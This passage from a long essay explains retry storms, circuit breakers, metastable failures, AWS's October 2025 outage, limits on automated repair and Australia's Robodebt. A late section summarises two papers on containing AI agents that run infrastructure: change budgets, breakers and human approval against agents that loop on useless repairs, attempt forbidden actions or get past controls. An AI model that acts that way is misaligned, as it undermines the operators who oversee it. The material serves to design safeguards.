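Unlike Knight's router, which repeated orders because of a mistake in its code, online services repeat failed requests on purpose, because a second attempt often succeeds. When a customer loads a page on a shopping site, for example, code in the browser may call a frontend server, which calls a backend server, which calls a database. When a call fails, the program that made it decides automatically whether to try again. If it stops trying, it reports the failure to the program that called it, which then makes the same decision.

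Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, describes an overloaded database that fails while the three programs above it each make up to four attempts. The backend calls the database four times before reporting a failure. The frontend calls the backend up to four times, and the browser does the same with the frontend, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, three tries at each of five layers produce 243 calls.

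This multiplication adds few calls while the database is healthy, so engineers who measure traffic on an ordinary day will see few retries. The layers together keep trying until one call to the database succeeds or 64 have failed. If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls is (1 − p^64)/(1 − p). That is 1.01 when 1 per cent of calls fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90 per cent fail and 64 when they all do. In an overload, too much traffic causes the failures, and each retry adds more.

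### Closed, open and half-open

Programmers commonly credit the software circuit breaker to Michael Nygard, who described it in his book *Release It!* (2007). The AWS engineer Marc Brooker is not sure the idea began there (*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, 2022).

The breaker is a piece of code around the calls that one service makes to another. It has three states:

- Closed is the normal state. Calls go through, and the breaker counts how many fail. (As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means connected, and *Distributed Application Architecture Patterns* warns that the electrical terms can mislead programmers.)
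- Open is the state after failures reach a set limit. The caller gets an error at once, and no call goes out. Some callers use a fallback instead, such as a stored copy of an earlier answer or a page without one optional feature.
- Half-open follows after a set wait. The breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens for another wait.

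The reset rule therefore tests whether the service has recovered, much as the CME checks the likely reopening price before it restarts a futures market. Some breakers also give trial calls less time to succeed. *Napkin Problem 11* explains that the breaker library Semian has a separate setting for this because waiting for a slow answer is acceptable when the service is healthy, but not when it is probably still down.

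Making calls fail at once can protect the caller as well as the service it calls. Google gives the example of a frontend with 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. The frontend receives 1,000 requests a second and answers each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5 per cent of requests start to hang, and the frontend waits 100 seconds before giving up on each. Those 50 requests a second would need 5,000 threads. The frontend can now handle only about a fifth of its traffic, although 95 per cent of the requests don't need the part that failed. A breaker would free the threads by making the hanging calls fail at once.

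This kind of breaker measures the share of calls that fail, whereas the trading limits measured prices or orders. A service that quickly returns wrong answers will not trip it, because every call counts as a success.

### One trip and recovery in Hystrix

Netflix's Hystrix was a widely used breaker library for Java, though Netflix no longer develops it. According to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for a set of Java tools that included Hystrix, a Hystrix breaker opens by default when a rolling ten-second window contains more than 20 calls and more than half of them have failed.

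Suppose a program makes ten calls a second, so the window holds 100 calls. Every call succeeds until a fault makes all calls fail immediately. The fault lasts 12 seconds, and the breaker waits five seconds before each trial call.

| Seconds since the fault began | What happens | State of the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every call starts to fail | closed |
| 5.1 | The 51st failure takes the share above half | open |
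| 10.1 | A trial call fails | half-open, then open again |
| 12 | The service recovers | open |
| 15.1 | A trial call succeeds | half-open, then closed |

The failing service received 52 calls in those 12 seconds instead of 120. But the breaker stayed open for about three seconds after the service recovered, and blocked about 30 calls that would have succeeded. A shorter wait would block fewer of these calls but send more trial calls while the service is still failing.

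The same settings can also keep the breaker from tripping when it should. If 40 per cent of calls fail all day, the breaker never opens. If the program makes only one call a second, the window holds ten calls, too few for the breaker to act even when all of them fail. This can happen in a busy system too, because each copy of a program normally keeps its own count. A hundred copies making one call a second each will keep sending 100 calls a second to a dead service.

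### Partial failures and small samples

Large services often fail in part. Brooker gives the example of a database that keeps customers' records on three groups of servers, for names from A to H, I to R, and S to Z. Suppose the A-to-H servers become overloaded while the others work normally. With the Hystrix settings, a breaker that covers the whole database opens if these failures make up more than half of all calls, and customers in the other two groups lose a service that was working for them. If the share is below half, the breaker stays closed and has no effect.

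A separate breaker for each group of servers would have the right scope, but the caller would have to know how the database divides its records. Brooker argues that callers mostly shouldn't know this, because they would then depend on another team's internal design.

Some engineers use the breaker only to stop retries and let every first attempt through. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated this design with 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. He compared it with no retries, with three retries per call, and with a token bucket in which each successful call earns a fraction of a retry. The breakers stopped retries at about half the failure rate he had expected, because each client estimated the failure rate from only its own few calls.

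Suppose a breaker is set to trip when 10 per cent of a client's recent calls fail, and the true failure rate is 5 per cent. A client with 1,000 recent calls will almost never reach that threshold, but a client with ten reaches it with a single failure, and the chance of at least one failure in ten calls is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

Brooker then divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, the breakers tripped too early and the system behaved almost as if it had no retries. The token buckets instead allowed retries almost without limit, because each client started with a full bucket and made too few calls to empty it. Clients could share their counts, but they would then have to find one another and communicate, which adds considerable complexity. The simulated service failed at the same rate however many calls it received, so the results don't show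 which design is better at preventing an overload.

### Retry budgets, deadlines and hop counts

Other limits cap the retries themselves or are passed along the chain with each request. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two retry budgets. A client makes at most three attempts at any request, and it retries only while retries make up less than 10 per cent of its traffic. If a datacentre is rejecting most requests, the three-attempt rule alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its original level. Adding the 10 per cent rule limits it to about 1.1 times. If three layers in a row each added a tenth, the last service would receive 1.33 times the original traffic.

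Google also suggests giving each running process a fixed retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute. This is easy to build, but the total limit grows with the number of processes, so 500 processes could together make 30,000 retries a minute.

To keep retries from multiplying across layers, Google lets only the layer directly above an overloaded service retry. When that layer gives up, it returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above it pass the failure on or return a simpler answer. Each request also records how many times the client has tried it. If a server's recent requests include many repeats, other servers are probably overloaded too, so it returns the same error straight away. Amazon likewise recommends retrying at a single point in the chain for operations that use few resources. It notes that a retry from the top of the chain can waste work that the lower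 layers have already done.

Retries are also dangerous when a call takes an action, such as sending a payment. A caller that receives no answer can't tell whether the service never acted or acted and then failed to reply, so trying again may send the payment twice. Amazon advises retrying such calls only if the service recognises repeats and carries out the request only once.

A deadline limits how long the whole chain may run. In Google's example, server A allows 30 seconds for a request, works on it for seven, then calls server B with a deadline of 23 seconds. B works for four seconds and calls server C with a deadline of 19 seconds. If B set a fixed deadline instead, C could continue working after A's 30 seconds had run out. But a deadline doesn't limit the number of calls, and a fast program can make thousands of them in 19 seconds. A service should also finish some steps even when time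 has run out. Google suggests that a long catch-up job should check its deadline just after saving its progress, so that the work isn't lost.

A hop count limits the number of steps in a chain. Every packet on the internet carries a number that each router reduces by one, and a router that reduces it to zero discards the packet. This stops packets from circling forever when two routers each send them to the other. Requests between services can carry a similar number. Google's attempt count could not be used to detect that service A had called B and B had called A, because it records only repeats of one call. Google's approach is to prevent such loops by designing systems so that each layer calls only the layers below it.

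### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, called this pattern a metastable failure and illustrated it with examples from Facebook. Brooker (2021) thought the paper important but less novel than claimed, since similar problems were already known in control engineering and health care.

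A small extension of an example from Google shows how it happens. A service can answer 10,000 requests a second, and 10,100 arrive. It rejects the excess, and the callers retry every rejected request a second later, without limit. Suppose also that rejecting a request takes a fifth as much work as answering one (an invented figure). If T requests arrive in a second, counting retries, the service can answer

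(10,000 − 0.2T)/0.8

of them once T exceeds 10,000. More retries therefore mean fewer answers. After 11 seconds, more than 5,000 rejected requests are waiting to try again.

New requests now fall to 9,000 a second, which the service would normally handle easily, but retries bring the total to more than 14,000. The service answers fewer than 9,000 of these, so the number of retries keeps growing. Within about another 25 seconds, the total passes 50,000 a second and the service does nothing except reject requests. If new requests had fallen a few seconds earlier, the service would have recovered by itself.

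*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Of these, 21 came from a search of public incident reports, more than 600 of them according to slides by Huang (2022), and one came from inside Twitter. The failures include at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM in June 2021 lasted more than three days.

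Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. About 45 per cent began with engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or an undetected bug, and about 35 per cent involved a surge in traffic. Some cases had more than one trigger. Public reports often leave out details, so the researchers had to use judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the figures don't show how common metastable failures are among all faults, or how often services recover before anyone writes a report.

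Huang and colleagues also derive a load below which a service always recovers once the trigger has gone. That load is C/(w × v), where C is the service's normal capacity, w is the most that retries can multiply its traffic, and v is the most that the overload can divide its capacity. The table below is for a capacity of 10,000 requests a second, with v set to 1 on the assumption that capacity returns to normal.

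| Retry rule | Largest multiplication of traffic | Load below which recovery is certain |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 10,000 a second |
| Retry budget of about a tenth | 1.1 | 9,091 a second |
| Three attempts at one layer | 3 | 3,333 a second |
| Four attempts at each of three layers | 64 | 156 a second |

A service above that load may still recover, depending on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts. Few companies would pay for three times the capacity they need just to be certain of recovery. One system in the study, a database cluster that normally ran at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity, recovered by itself when the trigger ended. Its outage lasted about ten minutes. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations of a particular service to predict more precisely when it becomes vulnerable.

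### When a breaker ends the overload

A metastable failure ends only when something breaks the loop that sustains it. In more than half of the public cases, engineers cut traffic. Other fixes included restarting servers and adding capacity. A breaker can cut traffic automatically. In the worked example, if every caller's breaker opens for five seconds and the callers abandon the blocked requests, the service resumes with 9,000 new requests a second and no retries, and it works normally.

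If the callers instead save the blocked requests for later, five seconds of waiting creates a backlog of 45,000 requests. When the breakers close, these arrive along with 9,000 new ones, and the service can't answer any of them. Callers could avoid this by releasing the backlog slowly. They also need to spread out their trial calls and retries, since a fixed wait can bring them all back at the same moment. Amazon does this by adding a small random delay, known as jitter.

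Traffic must also fall far enough for crashed servers to recover. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Once it is crashing, reducing traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because restarted servers crash again as soon as requests reach them. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, traffic has to fall to about 1,000. A breaker that blocks only retries would not cut traffic that far, because the first attempts alone are too many.

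A service that has recovered from a fault may handle less load than it did before. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second, behind a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90 per cent of requests, so that together they serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database and most of them time out, which prevents the cache from refilling. A breaker can block these requests, but one successful trial call shows only that the database can answer one request, and closing the breaker then sends it the full 3,000 a second. Google advises raising the load slowly while the cache fills.

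Some metastable failures persist without retries. At Twitter, a load test on a busy day left one service with long queues. The queues used up memory, so the service spent more time clearing memory, which slowed its work and made the queues longer. Engineers cut the load more than once before the success rate stopped falling. A retry budget would not have broken that loop, but a breaker that blocked enough ordinary requests might have.

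### Amazon's objection to breakers

Amazon's engineers object that a breaker gives a system a second mode of behaviour, which is hard to test and can considerably lengthen recovery. The system usually runs with the breaker closed, so its owners have little experience of what happens when it opens. A fallback may contain an unnoticed bug or send a surge of traffic to another service. Google similarly warns that code for emergency modes often doesn't work if it never runs. Its remedy is to run a few servers near overload regularly, so that engineers see the emergency mode in use.

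Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket in each client. In 2016 it added one to the AWS software development kit (SDK), which customers use to call its services. Clients always send first attempts, so they don't need a trial call to discover that a service has recovered. The disagreement is partly about words, because AWS calls the SDK's ability to stop retrying during outages "circuit-breaking".

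A bucket of this kind limits retries but not first attempts. The caller also still has to wait for each hanging call, which is how Google's frontend ran out of threads. Short deadlines shorten the wait but also cut off requests that are slow for good reasons.

Google's adaptive throttling reduces first attempts as well, without switching abruptly between two modes. Each client counts the requests its program has tried to make in the last two minutes and how many of them the service accepted. Once the requests exceed twice the number accepted, the client starts to drop some at random, with probability

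(requests − 2 × accepted)/(requests + 1).

If a client has tried to make 1,000 requests and the service has accepted 100, the client drops about 80 per cent of its requests. It still sends roughly 200 in every 1,000, and the service rejects about half of those. As the service accepts more, the client drops fewer. Google reports that this works well in practice, but says it may not suit clients that call only occasionally, because they have too little recent information about the service. The steady stream of rejected requests also uses more resources than an open breaker would.

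### Slack's breakers for software tests

Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes breakers more favourably. The messaging company runs many automated tests on its programmers' changes, and a system called Checkpoint sends this work to other internal services. By 2020, requests were growing by 10 per cent a month and overloads were spreading from one service to the next. When results were late, programmers requested the same tests again, which made the queues longer.

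Slack put breakers in Checkpoint rather than in each calling program. The breakers use measurements from the services themselves, such as error rates and queue lengths, so they avoid the small-sample errors of Brooker's simulated clients. When a breaker opens, Checkpoint postpones tests until the service recovers. Slack also drops some work altogether, including tests of code that a programmer has since replaced and retries of tests that keep failing.

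These breakers have no half-open state. Checkpoint rechecks the measurements, using figures up to a minute old in one published example, and resumes postponed work when they improve. It also limits how many jobs run at once, which should reduce the surge when that work returns. If the measurements are unavailable, the breaker stays closed and lets tests through, so a failure of the monitoring system doesn't stop everyone's work, but the breaker gives no protection if monitoring fails in the same outage. Slack had each breaker only send alerts before allowing it to block anything, which let engineers check its decisions without risk.

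Slack reports no cascading failures in its internal tools in the two years after it installed the breakers, although such incidents had been common before. The average wait for test results did not grow, probably because many of the postponed tests would otherwise have failed and needed another run. This is a company's account of its own project, and Slack was also changing how it ran tests during those years, so the breakers may not be the only cause of the improvement. The setting was also favourable, because a programmer can usually wait ten minutes for a test and nobody needs the result for code that has already changed, whereas a customer trying to pay may leave.

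## The AWS outage of October 2025 and limits on automated repair

A software breaker stops calls to a service that seems to be failing. Repair automation goes further by taking the failing part out of use and then restarting, reinstalling or replacing it. At Cloudflare, a program called Phoenix regularly looks for datacentres with broken servers, tests the servers, reinstalls those that pass and returns them to use without human intervention. The main attraction of such automation is speed. Engineers at Google used to need 30 to 90 minutes to switch an advertising database to a standby copy by hand. A program later did it in under 30 seconds in 95 per cent of cases.

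The danger is that the automation acts on a measurement that may be wrong. If a health check wrongly fails one healthy server in a thousand, a service with 1,000 servers loses about one per round of checks, which does little harm. But a fault in the checking system can fail all 1,000 in the same round, and the automation then withdraws them as fast as it can.

Each withdrawal also increases the load on the remaining servers. If servers normally run at 60 per cent of capacity and the automation removes a fraction f of them, the others run at 0.6/(1 − f) of capacity. They reach full capacity when f is 0.4. Beyond that, they respond slowly and start to fail their checks because they really are overloaded, so the automation removes them too.

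A misread signal can also destroy data. Google had set up one large database cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automated program treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the whole cluster, though Google had live copies elsewhere.

### An empty record for DynamoDB

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on it, and the resulting failures lasted into the next afternoon. The main account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), which gives all times in Pacific Daylight Time.

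Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. Two pieces of software, the Planner and the Enactor, keep DynamoDB's DNS entries current. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests among servers, and regularly produces a plan for which ones should receive traffic and how much. The Enactor applies the plan to DNS. AWS runs three independent Enactors in three Availability Zones, which are groups of datacentres designed to fail separately.

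Shortly before 11:48 p.m., one Enactor was working through its list of addresses unusually slowly. It had checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote this plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main regional address. The faster Enactor had just started a clean-up of plans many generations out of date, and the clean-up deleted the old plan while DNS was using it. This left the main address with no entries and blocked every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

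A single routine deletion did the damage, so a limit on the pace of changes would not have prevented it, but a rule that the main address must always keep at least one entry would have. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would correct the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It did not describe those protections.

### The order of recovery

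Engineers traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, once the copies of the empty record stored on their computers had expired.

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, took much longer to recover. One of its management programs holds a lease on each physical server and confirms it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the outage these leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it put them back in the queue. These retries kept the program overloaded even though DynamoDB was working again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting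 some of the program's machines to clear their queues.

| Time on 20 October | What recovered |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 5:28 a.m. | Leases on all physical servers; some virtual servers start again |
| 9:36 a.m. | Load balancers, after engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 in full, after engineers remove the throttles |
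| 2:09 p.m. | Automatic failover for load balancers |
| 2:20 p.m. | Services that run customers' software in containers |

### Health checks that failed healthy servers

The load balancers had begun to fail at 5:30 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered. Virtual servers were starting again by then, but a backlog delayed the network settings that let them communicate.

AWS's Network Load Balancer (NLB) has a separate health-check system that removes unhealthy machines from DNS. That morning, the system brought new virtual servers into service before they had received their network settings, so some checks failed even though the load balancer's machines and the customers' servers behind it were healthy. The next check often succeeded, so the system kept removing machines and putting them back.

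All this switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which takes a load balancer's capacity in a whole Availability Zone out of use. Connections failed where the remaining zones could not carry a customer's traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36. Healthy capacity came back into use and the connection errors stopped, about four hours after they had begun. AWS left failover off for another four and a half hours, so if a zone had really failed in that time, engineers would have had to take it out of use themselves.

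From 7:04, other automation responded to the failed checks by terminating virtual servers that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. EC2 could not yet replace them reliably, so Lambda ran short of capacity. AWS throttled background work to keep the remaining capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer.

Redshift, a service for analysing large stores of data, has a program that replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It started replacing many of these machines while EC2 could not supply new ones, and customers could not query the affected clusters. Engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing at 6:45 a.m. but did not restore the last clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. A rule that delays each removal until a replacement is running would have preserved Lambda's capacity, but it might not have helped the Redshift clusters, because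 their credentials had already expired.

### Amazon's velocity control

AWS says it is adding "a velocity control mechanism to limit the capacity a single NLB can remove" when failed health checks cause a zone to fail over. "Velocity" suggests a limit on how fast capacity is removed, but the rest of the sentence could equally describe a cap on the total removed. AWS gives no figure, time window or reset rule.

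Suppose a load balancer has equal capacity in three zones and runs at 55 per cent of the total (the figures are invented). Losing one zone raises the load on the other two to about 83 per cent, which they can handle, but losing two raises the load on the last to 165 per cent. Limiting automated removals to one zone per hour would delay that overload by an hour, while allowing only one zone to be out at a time would prevent it by keeping the second in service until the first returned.

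The control applies to each load balancer separately. This suits customers, since each depends on the capacity of their own load balancer. But if one fault makes the checks give wrong results for thousands of load balancers, each can still remove capacity up to its limit, and AWS's description doesn't mention a cap on the total.

There is no public evidence that the control works. In September 2026 the summary still described it as something AWS was adding, though AWS may have finished it without updating the page. As of July 2026, the October 2025 outage was the latest entry in AWS's *Post-Event Summaries*, the list of its public reports on major failures. The lack of a later entry doesn't show whether the control works, because AWS would not publish such a report about an outage that the control had prevented.

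### Two earlier accidents

AWS had added limits of this kind after an outage of S3, its file storage service, on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an employee investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed many more, including servers that tracked where every file in the region was stored. Two subsystems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

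The cause was a typing mistake, but the tool had the same weakness as repair automation without limits. AWS said it "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", and changed it to remove capacity more slowly and block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

Google's *Emergency Response*, another chapter of the book on running reliable services, describes a larger mistake. During a routine test, Google's automation received two requests in a row to shut down the same small group of servers. On the second request, it looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty result. It passed this as a filter to the machine database, which interpreted an empty filter as every machine. The automation then queued small installations around the world, which relay users' requests, to have their disks wiped.

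When alerts began arriving from everywhere, engineers stopped all of their team's automation. Within an hour they had moved the traffic to larger installations, which Google managed differently and had enough spare capacity. Users may have noticed slower responses, but Google still answered their requests. Rebuilding most of the wiped capacity took three days, and the last machines took another month or two.

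### Rate, share and minimum level

These accidents involve three kinds of limit. A rate limit caps how many parts the automation may remove in a given time. A share limit caps the proportion that may be out of use at once. A minimum level is the amount of working capacity that must remain. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 600 of them at its busiest, and a faulty check fails them all. (The figures are invented.)

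| Limit | Servers removed in the first hour | What happens if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 10 | Only 600 are left after 40 hours, and removals continue |
| 5 per cent out of use at once | 50 | Removals stop at 50 until some servers return |
| At least 700 in use | 300 | Removals stop at 300 |

The rate limit allows the least damage early on and gives people the most time to notice the problem, but it never stops the removals. A share limit stops them if the share is of a fixed total. If the automation deletes removed servers from its inventory and recalculates 5 per cent of what is left, only 599 servers remain after ten rounds. A share limit also fails if a faulty repair marks broken servers as ready, because the automation can then remove another server for each one marked.

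The minimum level protects the service most directly, but it allows 300 removals within seconds. If removal means wiping a disk, staff may then spend days rebuilding machines even though customers noticed nothing. The level also has to rise with demand, because a figure that was safe two years ago may be too low after the service has grown. The New York exchanges had a similar problem with limits set in points, which came to represent smaller percentage falls as the Dow rose.

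Google uses several of these limits together. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a central service, set up in 2009, that approves or refuses actions proposed by other automation. One example rule allows at most 1 per cent of a certain type of load balancer in each datacentre to be sent for decommissioning per hour, so removing them all from a datacentre would take at least 100 hours. Another allows at most 5 per cent of the machines that deliver stored content to be rebooting at once in any datacentre. Because one service keeps the count, two repair programs can't each use the full allowance.

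The service can also refuse an action because of current conditions. For example, it might block changes that affect Google Search if the engineer on call for Search has recently received an alert. A rule called automatic braking stops approvals when recently approved actions have caused damage, for instance when upgraded network switches have broken.

Braking works only if the damage is visible. In one of Perot and Schulman's cases, a script for retiring old switches wrongly matched all of Google's load balancers of one type and sent them for decommissioning. The load balancers kept handling traffic because the instruction had not reached them, so a brake triggered by broken equipment would not have engaged. The 1 per cent limit would have stopped almost all the decommissioning requests. Perot and Schulman say the service has prevented many outages, but they give no figures.

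### Limits on AI agents that run infrastructure

Some companies now give repair work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Engineers can review the fixed steps of a conventional repair program beforehand, but an agent may try a repair nobody anticipated. Recent agent designs still rely on much the same limits.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Each agent is limited in how many changes it may make in a time window, and its tool use, spending and the amount of text its model processes are also capped. A breaker opens if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, such as one application, repeatedly attempts something forbidden, or makes a change that does not improve the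 signal that prompted it. The problem then goes to a person.

The paper gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting an application whose errors come from a database behind it. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely kind of harm in practice because they involve no attacker. The remedy is to stop and notify someone when the same fix has failed several times, which Google's early programs for setting up clusters did before AI agents existed.

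Counting failures separately for each object can still allow many useless repairs when the objects fail from the same cause. Suppose each application's breaker opens after three failed repairs (the paper gives no number) and a database fault affects 200 applications. The agent can make 600 useless restarts before every breaker opens. A budget of 20 changes an hour would spread those restarts over 30 hours, and someone would probably find the faulty database in that time.

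The design also sets a minimum. The Kubernetes cluster rejects any request from an agent to reduce an application to zero running copies, even if the agent gets around the other controls. This rule alone would still allow a cut from 100 copies to one, but the design also requires a person to approve such changes in systems that customers use.

Podala Narasimha proposed these limits and evaluated them by reasoning through four imagined incidents. The paper reports no measurements and leaves experiments to future work.

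Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, apply limits to agents that release new versions of software. Companies often send a small share of users to a new version first to test it. At one level of autonomy, the agent may withdraw a faulty version without approval only while that version receives at most 20 per cent of traffic. This limits the effect of a mistaken withdrawal, but if a faulty version has reached 60 per cent of users, the agent must wait for a person when a quick withdrawal is most urgent. Before release, the agent may retry a failed set of tests only twice, or three times with a supervisor's review. The agent also must not act on a running system's health while alerts are noisy. A similar rule might have helped AWS when its health checks kept alternating between failure and success.

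Baqar and colleagues report an eight-week trial on one web application, but it is weak evidence. They describe the results as simulated, and their figures conflict. The time from a code change to its release falls from 4.8 to 3.6 hours in their table, but from 5.2 to 3.4 hours in the text. They report one blocked policy violation in the table and none in the text. They also did not compare the agents with and without the limits, so the trial could not show what the limits contributed even if the figures agreed.

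### When the failure is real

A limit on repair also delays recovery when many parts have really failed. If a power fault destroys 400 of the 1,000 servers in the earlier example, automation limited to replacing ten an hour needs 40 hours to replace them. With a limit of 50 at a time, and each replacement taking an hour, it needs eight hours.

A minimum level can prevent the repair completely. Only 600 servers still work, which is below the minimum of 700, so a program that blocks all removals below that level will not remove the dead servers either. The designer could exempt dead servers, but the program would then have to rely on the same health check whose errors the limit is meant to guard against.

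Google's recovery from the disk wipe shows that a low cap can hinder repair. A software fault limited each machine that ran reinstallations to two at a time, which was too few for the thousands of wiped servers. Engineers had to adjust the system during the emergency.

The throttles that helped end the overload in AWS's EC2 service also rejected customers' requests after virtual servers had begun to start again. Engineers began relaxing the throttles at 11:23 a.m., almost six hours after that recovery began. Lifting them much earlier could have brought the overload back, because network settings were delayed until 10:36. AWS plans to improve the throttle on the system that distributes those settings by tying it to the length of the queue. The throttle could then admit more work as the backlog shrinks, without an engineer having to change it.

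A designer can reduce the delay by setting looser limits for actions that are easy to undo. Returning a healthy server to traffic takes moments, while reinstalling a wiped one may take days. Easily undone actions still need a limit on the share of capacity they can remove or a minimum that must remain, because AWS's load balancers caused hours of errors even though every removal they made was reversible.

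Human approval can also allow a system to exceed a strict limit, but Podala Narasimha acknowledges that it slows repairs and that people who receive too many requests may stop checking them carefully. Google lets engineers override its central service for urgent work, such as installing a security fix faster than the normal rate allows. Each override has a maximum duration and expires automatically, unlike Citigroup's loosened price control.

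## Automated welfare decisions in Australia

Two automated welfare systems in Australia made mistakes for years. Robodebt demanded repayment of debts that many people did not owe, and the Targeted Compliance Framework cancelled job seekers' payments without a step that the law required. A family that loses its benefits may miss the rent before anyone corrects the mistake, whereas engineers can usually rebuild a server that faulty automation has wiped. No automatic trigger stopped either system. The government ended Robodebt after a court ruling, and a senior official paused part of the Framework almost ten months after lawyers had questioned it.

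### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government started a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. In July 2016 the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, introduced an online system to do much of the work, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017).

The chain began when software compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, as iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* explains. When the two differed, the system sent a letter asking the person to check the figures online. If the person did not respond, it averaged the tax office's figure over the period, worked out the benefits due on that basis and recorded any overpayment as a debt. Centrelink then pursued the debt, sometimes through private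 collectors. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reports an accusation that Centrelink sent cases to collectors before people could dispute them.

Averaging gives wrong answers because Centrelink assesses benefits fortnight by fortnight. Suppose (with invented figures) that someone is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $550 in each. They then find a job and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other half of the year. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, they appear to have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight while unemployed. The system records a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, although the person owes nothing.

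People could prevent this by entering their real earnings for each fortnight, which might mean finding payslips from years earlier. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reports that the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the system had moved complicated fact-finding from the department to the individual. Failing to respond therefore counted against people, even if they had never received the letter.

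By early 2017 Centrelink was sending about 20,000 notices a week. News reports at the time put the volume when staff handled the cases at about 20,000 a year, so automation raised the pace roughly fiftyfold. Bushell-Embling gives a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or about 4,000 mistaken notices a week. The true rate is hard to establish, because a case in which someone never replied and then paid an averaged debt would look correct in the department's records.

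The damage came from the number of cases. Each case was a single chain in which one decision led to at most one other, so the caps on depth and fan-out that contain other chains would not have helped.

### Warnings and repayment

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. The Ombudsman's office started monitoring the automated system in July 2016, the month it was introduced (Manthorpe, 2019, *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*). After months of complaints, the office opened an investigation in January 2017.

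That investigation led to a report in April, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). According to The Register, the report found that the system could assess debts correctly, but that the department knew of its flaws, including the risk of averaging incomes, and did little about them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote in *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. On the same day, the Australian Greens complained in *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017) that the department was still averaging incomes, even for people with irregular work.

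The Ombudsman's eight recommendations concerned the system's fairness, transparency and usability. Two years later, his office found that the department had carried out most of them, and the office made four more. Despite these changes, the department was still raising debts by an unlawful method.

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020. A later government set up a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, and counted more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme took more than $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each, according to InDaily's *‘Freight train of misery’* (2023). The government at the time agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020, and almost 200,000 people had their debts wiped in October 2022.

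The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. In a passage the Ombudsman later quoted, the commission called removing people from the process a key factor in the harm. It also blamed careless design and the suppression of concerns.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

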